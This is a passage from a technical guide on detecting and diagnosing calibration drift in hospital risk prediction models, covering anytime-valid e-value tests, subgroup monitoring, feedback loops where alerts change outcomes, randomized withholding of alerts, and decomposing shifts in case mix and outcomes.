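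Each model's first recalibration came in 2014, and four of the twelve recalibrations came in 2020, when the pandemic changed both the patients and the outcomes. This pattern is believable, and twelve alarms in thirty model-years would be manageable. But nobody knows when real drift began in these data, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or detection delay from them. The study also covered more than 150,000 operations a year, far more than one hospital performs.

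Wrong records can distort the result of any method that estimates the slope. Suppose someone mistypes a blood result, the model predicts a 99% risk of sepsis, and the patient is fine. With the same step of 0.01, this record lowers *b* by 0.045, about 30 times the effect of an ordinary patient without sepsis. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, measured the effect of such records on a standard test of model fit. When the model was correct, one corrupted record in a thousand raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%, and ten in a thousand raised it to 63%.

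Ebrahim's remedy is to sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into ten equal groups, and compare observed with expected events in each group. A patient with a mistyped value then shares a group with many whose records are correct, which limits the error's effect. Testing a fixed model on new patients this way requires only predictions and outcomes. With ten groups, the test had about the same average power as the usual test of intercept and slope. When ten records in a thousand had reversed values, its false-alarm rate stayed below 10%, but the usual test's rate did not. However, the test is designed to be used once, so a hospital that repeats it every month still faces a growing chance of a false alarm.

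### Evidence that stays valid at every look

An *anytime-valid test* lets the hospital check the results after every patient, for as long as it likes, while keeping the probability of ever getting a false alarm below a chosen limit. These tests use *e-values*, which are numbers that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the model is calibrated. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

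The easiest way to get one is to bet on a specific alternative. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 5% for each of 1,000 patients, and the hospital worries that the odds are really 1.5 times higher. That would make the risk 7.3%. For each patient, the hospital divides the probability of the outcome under the alternative by its probability under the model:

event: 0.0732 / 0.05 = 1.463,

no event: 0.9268 / 0.95 = 0.976.

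If the model is right, the average of these factors is 0.05 × 1.463 + 0.95 × 0.976 = 1. The hospital starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by each patient's factor.

| Events among 1,000 patients | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.7 |
| 69 | 27 |
| 70 | 40 |

The alarm line is 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% limit. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair casino. However he bets, his chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in twenty, because otherwise he could average more than a dollar by stopping there. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers all future looks together, so nobody has to plan how many there will be. Seventy events take the evidence to twice the alarm line, although they would not have set off the control chart with limits at three standard deviations.

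Sixty events are a fifth more than the 50 the model predicted, but the evidence is slightly below 1 because 60 is nearly halfway between 50 and the 73 that would be expected under the alternative. If the true number stays at 60 a month, this test will probably never signal. The hospital can avoid this by splitting its starting stake equally between two alternatives, such as odds 1.5 times and 1.2 times higher. Under the second alternative, a month with 60 events multiplies the evidence by 2.7, so four such months multiply it by 52. Since half of the stake was on that alternative, the total reaches about 26 in the fourth month and the test signals.

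A long stable period delays the detection of later drift. Each month with 50 events multiplies the evidence by 0.012, so after a year the evidence is about 10⁻²³. If the odds of an event then rise by half, each month with 73 events multiplies the evidence by 135, and the evidence takes nearly another year to reach 20. The test therefore has to allow for drift that begins partway through monitoring.

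One solution is to run a separate bet from every possible starting month and give each a share of the original stake. If the bet starting in month *m* gets a share of 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)), the shares add up to 1 and the guarantee holds. If drift begins in month 13, the bet starting that month has to multiply its stake by 13 × 14 × 20 = 3,640 to reach 20 times the original stake. Two months with 73 events are enough for it to do so.

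Alternatively, the monitor can give every starting month a full stake. It then detects drift faster, but its guarantee is weaker. With an alarm line of 20, false alarms occur no more than once every 20 steps on average. Xu simulated 12-year periods with a slope exactly at the limit of what the monitor should tolerate, and a test of this kind gave a false alarm in 49% to 58% of runs. Xu could reduce this to about 5% by raising the alarm line, but had to simulate the whole period to find the right height.

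Most of the evidence that this matters in practice comes from outside medicine. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied systems in which one language model judges another's answers. When nothing had changed, a standard test on a rolling window gave false alarms in 75% of data streams from one dataset and 67% from the other, while an e-value test did so in 3%. The e-value test also detected at least 83% of cases of each kind of drift tested. A hospital that uses a language model to label charts could have the same problem as these systems, because a change in the labelling model looks like drift in the vendor's model. To tell the two apart, the hospital could have the labelling model repeatedly label a fixed set of charts that doctors have already labelled.

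With enough patients, any of these tests will also detect an error too small to matter. This is a concern for a score that the hospital converted into a probability itself, since the conversion is never exact. Valentin recommends setting an acceptable error in advance and testing whether the actual error exceeds it. Xu's monitor for the overall level, for example, allows an intercept of up to 0.10 in either direction, or odds about 10% too high or too low. Valentin also suggests one-sided tests that ignore errors in the safe direction. For sepsis, neither direction is altogether safe, because underestimating risk leads to missed patients and overestimating it leads to needless alerts. A hospital can still set a tighter limit on one side than on the other.

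### Two monitors from 2026

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which tests only for changes in calibration and ignores errors present from the start. It turns each prediction and its outcome into a single number between 0 and 1. For a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, this is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the event happens and between 0 and 0.95 if it doesn't. PITMonitor then ranks each new number among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If ranks start to cluster in one region, PITMonitor bets that the next one will fall there too, and the winnings are the e-value. It splits the stake between possible starting points for the change, using the shares described above. When it raises an alarm, it also estimates when the change began.

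Farran compared it with seven standard detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. The table shows four of the eight detectors, with their average delays measured in number of cases.

| Detector | False alarms | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that spreads from a few kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
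| Adwin | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor found the change in every stream in which it had not already given a false alarm, but Adwin did better in every column. PITMonitor's guarantee holds for any length of time, while Adwin's 0.9% applies to 2,500 cases of this particular kind. But the guarantee comes with much worse performance, particularly in the last column, where PITMonitor's delay is nearly 17 times as long as Adwin's. Page–Hinkley is mathematically a CUSUM chart, and Farran ran it with the software's default settings. Its result shows how badly such a chart can perform when nobody sets the alarm threshold for the data.

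The outcomes in this test were quantities. Each yes-or-no outcome contains less information, so the delays for a sepsis model would probably be longer. PITMonitor also gives an alarm when calibration improves, and it becomes slow after a long stable period because its betting pattern is based on so many old cases. Farran suggests resetting it from time to time and pairing it with a faster detector for early warning, though that detector would lack the guarantee.

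Xu's monitor separates the two most common kinds of drift, a change in how many events occur and a change in which people have them. For example, when interest rates fall, more people pay off their mortgages early, and a model of early repayment predicts too few. The lender then wants to know whether the model still identifies the borrowers who are more likely to repay early. Xu's method takes the month's number of events as given and tests only whether they happened to the people with higher predicted risks.

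For example, suppose three patients have predicted risks of 2%, 10% and 40%, and exactly one of them develops sepsis. If the slope is 1, the probability that a given patient is the one with sepsis is that patient's predicted odds divided by the sum of all three patients' predicted odds. If the slope is 0.5, the calculation uses the square roots of the odds instead.

| Predicted risk | Probability if slope is 1 | Probability if slope is 0.5 | Evidence for the lower slope |
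|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 11.1% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 25.8% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 83.5% | 63.2% | 0.76 |

If every patient's odds rise by half, the factor of 1.5 cancels in the division and the table stays the same. An event in a low-risk patient is evidence that the slope has fallen, while one in a high-risk patient is weak evidence that it has not. The last column contains e-values, so the hospital can multiply the monthly results together.

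Xu tested this on US mortgages in a public dataset from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders. In the final test period, from 2016 to 2025, the separate monitor for the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main slope test raised no alarm for either model, but a more sensitive rule for detecting any change in slope flagged a weaker slope in the unchanged model in April 2018.

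The drawback is again delay. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a version of the slope monitor detected the drop in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. It never raised an alarm when only the overall level changed. A CUSUM chart of the scores detected the drop after 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in about 81% of the runs in which only the level had changed. Xu had planned to halve the delay of the best rival, but the monitor did not do so.

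A calibration slope monitor detects drift much sooner when it has more cases. A lender with 50,000 loans needed a median of 2 months to show that a true slope of 0.90 was below 1, while one with 2,000 loans needed 26 months. A hospital with 10,000 adult stays a year has about 830 a month, so it would probably need years to confirm such a small change. This makes a slope monitor too slow to be the main alarm at most hospitals. It is more useful after a chart of observed minus expected events has signalled, to check whether adjusting the overall level of the predictions would be enough.

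### Late outcomes and seasons

When a model predicts readmission within 30 days, a patient who returns on day 3 can be labelled that day, but a patient who stays well cannot be labelled until day 30. A hospital that analyses labels as they arrive will therefore see a readmission rate that is far too high and wrongly conclude that the model underpredicts. It should include each patient only after the full 30 days, even if the patient was readmitted sooner, which adds a month to every delay given above. Davis and colleagues similarly left out operations from the last three months of 2023 so that every patient had complete follow-up.

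Late outcomes also complicate the use of e-values, whose guarantee assumes that each bet is fair given everything known so far. By the time a January patient's outcome is complete, the hospital already knows something about February's patients. If patients' outcomes are independent and the hospital fixed its alternatives beforehand, the guarantee still holds and the hospital can multiply the factors in order. The guarantee may not hold when outcomes are linked, as in an outbreak.

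Arnold and colleagues give a correction for outcomes that arrive *h* steps late. The hospital divides the steps into *h* streams, so that the previous outcome in a stream is known before the next bet. It multiplies the results of the bets within each stream, averages the highest value each stream has reached, and multiplies the alarm line by 2.718 × ln(*h*). With daily steps and a 30-day outcome, each stream contains a thirtieth of the patients and the line rises from 20 to 185. With monthly steps, the lag is two steps, each stream contains half of the patients, and the line rises only to 38. It is therefore much better to analyse such outcomes monthly than daily.

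Seasonal changes can look like drift too. If a model predicts slightly too few pneumonias every winter and too many every summer, a CUSUM chart may signal each January. Davis and colleagues gave their pneumonia model the month of surgery as an input, and its accuracy still varied with the seasons, though the seasonal pattern in calibration was weaker. PITMonitor's guarantee also fails here, because it holds only if nothing varies over time until the drift begins.

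A hospital can compare each month with the same month in earlier years, or multiply the expected number of events by the usual O/E ratio for that month. Both methods need several years of data, which a new model doesn't have. If the model underpredicts by a fifth every January, the adjusted chart will show nothing unusual, even though patients admitted in January still get predicted risks that are too low. The hospital should use the adjustment to find new problems and treat the seasonal error as a known problem.

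### Drift in one group of patients

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients each month are on the cancer ward, and their odds of sepsis double while nothing changes for anyone else. The ward then has 9.5 cases a month when the model predicts 5, and the whole hospital has 54.5 when the model predicts 50. Even with the best choice of alternative, a test on all the patients would typically need about 14 months for its e-value to reach 20. A test on the cancer ward alone, with doubled odds as the alternative, would need about two months.

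The hospital does not know in advance which group will drift, so it has to watch several. With ten groups, it can give each a tenth of the stake, so one group's evidence has to reach 200 to raise an alarm. The cancer ward would reach that level in a little over three months. Watching the groups separately therefore detects drift sooner, even with the stricter alarm line, when the drift is confined to one group. It is slower if all patients drift together, so the hospital should keep some of the stake for a test on everyone.

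In their surgical study, Davis and colleagues looked for such drift every quarter by comparing Black with White patients and women with men. There were too few patients of other races to study. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. The system triggered and chose recalibrations based on all patients together. These improved accuracy in both groups but did not change the gap between them.

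The results for women and men were less consistent. In all three of the original models, the gap in accuracy between women and men grew over the ten years. Recalibration brought it back to about its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the calibration gap between them narrowed. Recalibration then improved calibration more for men than for women, which widened that gap again.

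Because there were nearly ten times as many operations on men as on women, monitoring the whole population will mostly reflect the model's calibration for men. Recalibration widened the gap between the sexes even though calibration improved for both. A hospital that watched only the size of the gap would therefore have preferred the model whose calibration had worsened for men. It is safer to chart observed and expected events for each group first, and then look at the gap.

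Calibration drift is harder to detect in small groups of patients. In the first test of the mortality model, on about 34,000 operations from 2013, the O/E ratio for women was 0.34 lower than for men, with an interval from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher. Even a fifth of a year's operations in a national health system were too few to show whether the model's calibration differed between men and women, so a single hospital will need to collect data on a small group for a long time, or combine its figures with those of other hospitals that use the same model.

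## When the alert changes the outcome it predicted

A chart of observed and expected events can signal drift in a model that has not deteriorated, because staff have acted on its alerts and prevented some of the events it predicted. Suppose 100 patients each score 40% and the score is right, so without extra treatment 40 of them would develop sepsis. The hospital sends an alert for every score above 30%, and the treatment that follows halves the risk, so 20 patients develop sepsis. The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is 0.5, and the model appears to overpredict.

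Recalibrating the model so that these patients score 20% would make things worse, because they would fall below the threshold and the alerts would stop. Doctors would no longer give the early treatment, and the risk would return to 40%. The hospital could keep the alerts by lowering the threshold too, but a score of 20% would then mean the patient's risk with treatment, and a doctor might read it as a reason not to treat.

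*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that predicts low blood pressure in septic patients. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the prediction counts as wrong. The models that prompt the most effective treatment can therefore have the worst measured accuracy.

The size of the effect depends on the staff as well as the treatment:

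observed risk = predicted risk × (1 − *a* × *e*),

where *a* is the share of alerts that lead to treatment and *e* is the share of events that the treatment prevents. If *e* is 50% and nurses act on half of the alerts, the O/E ratio for flagged patients is 0.75. If they come to trust the model and act on all of them, it falls to 0.5, which looks like calibration drift.

Comparing patients just below and just above the alert threshold can help distinguish the alert's effect from an outcome shift. A new infection-control protocol lowers the risk in both groups, while an alert lowers it only above the threshold. If patients who score 29% have sepsis 29% of the time and those who score 31% have it 16% of the time, the alert is the likely reason. This comparison doesn't work if staff can see the scores and respond to a 29% too.

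Researchers can use this step to measure an alert's effect with a method called *regression discontinuity*. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which a deterioration score triggered a meeting between nurse and doctor. At the threshold, the alert and meeting reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. An effect that large would make a well-calibrated model look wrong for patients just above the threshold. The method assumes that patients just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, and it measures the effect only near the threshold.

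### Predictions that come true because care is withheld

The opposite can happen when a bad prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours don't get radiotherapy, although such tumours respond better to it. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

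| Tumour | Patients | Survivors if all get radiotherapy | Survivors if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the groups has widened. Whether a rise is a good sign depends on who got the treatment before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this for a model that either extends a treatment to some patients or withdraws it from some.

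| Who gets treatment under the model | Nobody got it before | Everybody got it before |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | A fall in AUROC means benefit | A rise means benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | A rise means benefit | A fall means benefit |

The proof covers a model with one yes-or-no input and a mix of patients that doesn't change. Most hospitals are more complicated, since many septic patients get antibiotics with or without an alert. The table is therefore more useful as a warning than for diagnosing a real model.

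van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that a useful model can lower its own AUROC, and that this sheds new light on results like Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model. It could explain only part of that result. Even if the alerts had halved the risk of every flagged patient, the model would still have missed half of all cases without them, instead of 67%.

Calibration would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40 survivors with fast-growing tumours and there were 20. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after launch cannot have changed the outcome it predicts. Either the same patients got the treatment as before, or the treatment made no difference to them. Good calibration after launch is therefore less reassuring than it sounds if the hospital bought the model to prevent the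 predicted event. (An alert could still save lives by speeding up the treatment of sepsis that it cannot prevent.)

Recalibration would then hide the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a rule against offering ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. He does not get ECMO and dies, as do others like him. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients, which is accurate only as long as they are not given ECMO.

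### Retraining on altered outcomes

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated what happens when hospitals retrain a model on outcomes it has helped change. They used intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. In the Boston data, they trained a model to predict death, then relabelled some of the deaths it correctly predicted in the next period as survivals, as if its warnings had saved those patients. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

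When warnings saved only 5% of these patients, one round of retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 44% to 27% at a threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the example of the 100 patients.

The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is doubtful. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when warnings saved 5% of patients and to 41% when they saved 50%, so preventing ten times as many deaths lowered it by only 7 more points. Something else probably caused part of the loss. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be low-risk, to represent neglect of patients rated as safe. If 10% of patients die, this adds about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, while the 5% rescue rate prevents about 4.5. The added deaths are also especially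 misleading for a model because they occur in patients who looked healthy.

One vendor's model can also reduce the accuracy of another's. In the Mount Sinai data, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a kidney injury. When a kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records. A new mortality model trained on those records had a specificity of 54% instead of 63%. In the published version of the study, two models used at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

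Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model information about which patients' care had changed, and tried leaving those patients out of the training data. Both remedies helped only partly and require a record of what staff did. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the patients affected by predictions. A hospital can log when each alert appeared, who saw it and what they ordered next, and most of the methods below require such a log.

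### Patients whose care did not change

The easiest method is to judge the model only on patients who did not get the extra treatment. Suppose the model gives 200 patients a score of 40%. Half of them look sicker at the bedside in ways the model does not take into account, and doctors treat more patients in that half than in the other.

| | Sicker | Less sick |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
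| Risk without treatment | 50% | 30% |
| Treated after the alert | 80 | 40 |
| Left untreated | 20 | 60 |
| Events among the untreated | 10 | 18 |

The true risk without treatment is 40%, as predicted, but only 28 of the 80 untreated patients (35%) have the event. The method would give the right answer if doctors' choices among patients with the same score were unrelated to risk, but doctors are trained to base treatment on risk.

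A hospital that only wants to detect change can make the weaker assumption that the bias stays constant. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that a constant bias cancels out. If everyone's risk rises by 10 points, the rate among untreated patients rises from 35% to 45%, so the hospital sees the whole change. But if doctors start to treat 95 of the sicker patients instead of 80, the rate drops to about 32% even though nobody's risk has changed.

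Their monitor is a CUSUM chart of calibration among untreated patients. It tracks outcomes at a given score because overall measures such as AUROC would change whenever the mix of untreated patients did. In simulations, doctors' heavy trust in the model did little harm to detection when risks shifted for both low-scoring and high-scoring patients. When the shift was concentrated in high-risk patients, detection took much longer because doctors treated nearly all of them, leaving few for the monitor to track. In the worst case, doctors changed their habits just as the model began to fail, and the chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%.

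The researchers also tested the monitor on 2,434 past operations in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after anaesthesia. They counted patients who got at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change began in May, when both the patients and the department's use of the drugs had changed. This shows that the chart can work with real data. But the researchers ran the model on old records, so no doctor had acted on its scores, and the test doesn't show whether the chart can still work when doctors do.

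The method needs little beyond the log. A hospital can use its list of untreated patients with high scores for the monthly calibration check, but the list is also worth a weekly review by a senior nurse to find out why nobody treated them. Without that review, the hospital would be open to the ethical objection that it was only collecting statistics on high-risk patients.

### Modelling the treatment

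If the hospital has recorded which patients looked sicker, it can correct the 35% by *inverse probability weighting*. Only 20 of the 100 sicker patients went untreated, so each of them stands for 5 patients. Each of the 60 less sick ones stands for 1.67. The estimate is then

(10 × 5 + 18 × 1.67) / 200 = 40%,

which is right. This assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' risk, and no test can confirm that. It also requires that some patients of every kind go untreated. If doctors treat all of the sicker patients, there is nobody left to stand for them, and the more the staff trust a model, the more likely this becomes.

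In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared such monitors in simulations of a readmission model whose warnings lead to follow-up appointments. They tracked PPV and its counterpart for negative predictions, the same measures within subgroups, and whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group. They tested each approach both when doctors chose freely who got an appointment and when the choice was partly random. They also ran a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment.

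The naive monitor was the fastest when risk changed for all patients, but only because the appointments had lowered its PPV before anything went wrong. In some other scenarios, it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for extreme predictions detected failures most reliably. It needs no weights, but when doctors' choices are not random, it still assumes that the records explain them. But a small group with poor calibration from the start can also set it off.

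Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed detection when the change affected patients without one. This was because doctors gave fewer appointments when they decided for themselves, which produced more data on patients without one.

A vendor could also build a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, but it requires good data on treatment, ideally from randomized trials, and a customer cannot add it to a finished product. The hospital can instead hire a statistician and spend some months learning how its doctors respond to alerts before the weighted monitoring begins. Nobody loses care in the process, but patients remain exposed to a possibly faulty model while the hospital relies on an assumption it cannot fully verify. A small random sample can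 show whether that assumption is badly wrong.

### Withholding some alerts at random

To get such a sample, the software randomly selects one in ten patients whose scores reach the threshold, sends no alert for them and hides their scores. If 1,000 patients score 40% and the treatment halves their risk, the hospital should see about 40 events among the 100 patients without an alert and 180 among the other 900. The 40% event rate without an alert, with an interval of 31% to 50%, shows that the model is still right. The difference between the two groups shows that the alert prevents about 20 events per 100 patients, give or take 10. No other method here measures both the model's accuracy and the alert's effect so directly.

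When a hospital withholds some alerts for comparison, it assumes that those patients get the same care they would have had without the model. But a nurse who has just answered three alerts may also watch a fourth patient more closely, even though that patient's alert was withheld. This would make the alert look less useful than it is and the model look worse calibrated.

Precise estimates are harder to get for rarer events. In the first section's example, 1,872 stays a year reach the threshold and 13% of them involve sepsis. Withholding a tenth of the alerts would yield about 24 sepsis cases a year for the estimate, and if the true O/E ratio were 1, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.45.

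The price in patients is the obvious objection, since the example expects 20 additional events among the 100 without an alert. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether the alert helps. For kidney injury, that reply is strong. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that gave alerts for 1,201 patients and usual care to 1,192. The groups did not differ in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death after seven days, and the alerts did not lead to more consultations with kidney specialists. (These alerts reported an injury that had already begun, so the trial says less about predictions.)

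Other kidney alerts may have done harm. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites a 2021 trial in which more patients at non-teaching hospitals died with alerts than without them. It also reports that 7 of 10 non-randomized trials found better outcomes, while the randomized ones were less favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no lower risk of death with alerts, but a lower risk that the injury would get worse. A model that predicts worsening could therefore appear to overestimate that risk once its alerts are live, even if they save no lives.

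The reply is weaker for sepsis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, with an interval of 9% to 29%. The kidney studies show why this association may overstate the benefit, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also describes a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours and raised the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 from 22.5 to 24.1.

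A hospital whose alert works like that one would find it hard to justify withholding it from very sick patients. It could randomly withhold alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who would probably be harmed least by missing one, and always send alerts for high scores. An ethics committee should approve the plan, including a rule for stopping early. The result would apply only to patients near the threshold, but errors there most affect the choice of threshold.

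### Staggering the launch

Alternatively, the hospital can use a *stepped-wedge* design, turning on alerts one ward at a time in random order while the software silently stores scores on the wards still waiting. Each month, the hospital compares wards that have alerts with wards that don't, allowing for differences between wards and changes over time. This mostly avoids the problem of nurses seeing alerts for some patients and not others, unless staff move between wards.

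Scott and colleagues used this design for a septic shock alert, according to the review that describes Gallo's study. The share of patients who got early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it, and the alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. A hospital with such a result could measure the model's calibration directly from patient outcomes, since the alert had hardly changed them. It would also have good reason to question whether the alert was useful. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for a larger test of this kind, a stepped-wedge trial of sepsis alerts on hospital wards.

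Randomizing whole wards or hospitals without a later switch is simpler to analyse, and van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best test of a model's safety. In a trial of this type at a Thai hospital, also in the internal medicine review, 68.4% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour with alerts, compared with 60.1% without them. But large trials can take years, as Balcarcel and colleagues point out, and the model may be out of date by the end. A staggered launch can measure the feedback at launch but cannot monitor the model afterwards, because no comparison group remains once every ward has the alert.

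Few hospitals can train the staff of every ward in the same week, so at most hospitals some wards would have to wait anyway for a tool the hospital has already paid for. Drawing lots for the order is fairer than starting with the ward whose manager asks first.

A hospital that already has an older alert needs to know whether a new one does better. One health system introduced an alert based on Epic's sepsis model at one hospital, together with an on-screen guide to treatment. Three others kept an alert based on SIRS, a set of signs of inflammation. A retrospective study of 5,368 admissions compared the first hospital with the other three and with itself before the change. Changing the alert seems to have made little difference to how soon patients received antibiotics. That would fit what Ostermayer and colleagues found in two Houston emergency departments, where the median time from Epic's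 alert to the start of sepsis was 0 minutes.

Without randomization, such a comparison assumes that the first hospital would otherwise have changed as the others did. It also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the guide, or show how either alert compares with no alert. An older alert can also affect the results of a silent trial. If staff were responding to SIRS alerts during the trial, their treatment had already altered the outcomes, and switching the old alert off at launch could make a new model appear to underpredict.

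### An outcome that treatment cannot alter

The hospital can also judge the model against something that treatment cannot change. This is often easy for software that reads scans. An alert about a blood clot may speed up treatment, but it cannot change whether the clot was present at the time of the scan. Radiologists still have to review some scans that the model did not flag, to avoid verification bias.

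Sepsis is harder because the alert predicts a future event. The hospital could measure procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, in blood drawn before the alert. This assumes that the marker's relation to later sepsis stays the same, and it tests only whether the model recognizes infection that is already present. The laboratory would have to use leftover blood from a random sample of patients, with and without alerts, because the alerts would affect which patients doctors chose to test.

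Laboratory costs limit the size of the sample. Finding a dangerous value in a patient whose doctor never asked for the test also raises an ethical problem. The laboratory should call the ward at once. The value already measured stays the same, even though the call may change the patient's treatment.

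## Finding the cause and choosing the repair

If the O/E ratio stays off target after a hospital has allowed for chance and for the effect of its own alerts, a data feed may have broken, the way the hospital assigns labels may have changed, or the vendor may have updated the model. These changes don't involve the patients, but each can look like a case-mix shift or an outcome shift in the monthly figures. The hospital should therefore rule them out before comparing patients.

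### The order of investigation

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Compare the model's inputs with the charts | The chart has values that the model lacks or reads wrongly |
| Changed label definition | Apply the old and new rules to the same charts | The two sets of labels differ |
| Vendor update | Look up the version and replay stored test cases | The same inputs now produce different scores |
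| Case-mix shift | Compare O/E ratios within groups of similar patients | The ratios are as before, but the groups have changed in size |
| Outcome shift | Make the same comparison within groups | The ratios themselves have changed |

The hospital can start by finding the date of the change and listing everything else that happened that week. A jump on a single day usually comes from a software change or a new rule, since the patient population rarely changes overnight.

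The hospital checks the data feed first because a fault there distorts every later comparison. Suppose lactate results stop reaching the sepsis model, and patients whose true risk is 7% now score 5%. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) rises from 1 to 1.4. An analyst who looked only at the model's inputs would find fewer patients with a high lactate, which looks like a case-mix shift, and more sepsis among patients without a lactate result, which looks like an outcome shift. Comparing the inputs with patients' charts reveals the fault, because the charts still contain the lactate results. If a fault affects 5% of patients, a random sample of 60 charts has a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient.

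A new label definition can change the figures even more. If Mass General Brigham had switched from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, its O/E ratio would have fallen by almost 60% with the same patients and model. If people assign the labels, the hospital can have its current reviewers relabel 50 old charts without seeing the original labels, then check whether the two sets agree.

Changes in testing habits are harder to catch. If the definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and doctors start to order more cultures, more patients will meet the definition. Reapplying the old definition won't reveal this, because the definition hasn't changed. The hospital has to count cultures per hundred patients.

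To check whether the vendor updated the model, the hospital needs a version number stored with each score or a truthful answer from the vendor. It can also ask other hospitals that use the model. If several saw their scores change in the same week, the vendor probably changed something. If only one did, the cause is more likely local.

The remaining explanation is a difference in the patients. Suppose the O/E ratio has always been 1.0 on the general wards and 1.5 on the cancer ward. If the cancer ward's share of expected events rises from 10% to 40%, this case-mix shift raises the hospital's overall ratio from 1.05 to 1.2, although the model works as well as before for both groups. If the ratio on the general wards had risen to 1.2 instead, the cause would be an outcome shift, or an unrecorded change in the patients that looks like one.

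### Dividing the damage between the two shifts

Often both shifts have happened, and the hospital wants to know how much each contributed. Suppose 80% of the patients in the vendor's test were low-risk and 20% were high-risk. The model was wrong about 5% of the low-risk patients and 20% of the high-risk patients, so its overall error rate was 8%. At the hospital, half of the patients are in each group, and the error rates are 5% and 30%. The overall rate there is 17.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points higher than in the vendor's test.

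One way to divide the increase in the error rate is to change the patient mix first. With the vendor's error rates and the hospital's patients, the overall rate would be 12.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points and the outcome shift for the other 5. The analyst could equally well change the error rates first. With the hospital's error rates and the vendor's patients, the overall rate would be 10%, so the outcome shift accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 7.5. The two answers differ because 3 points of the increase occur only when both changes happen together.

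Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the error rates on a *shared population*, made up mostly of the kinds of patients that are common in both places. They call the method DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. If a kind of patient makes up a share *p* of the vendor's data and *q* of the hospital's, its weight in the shared population is proportional to

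*p* × *q* / (*p* + *q*).

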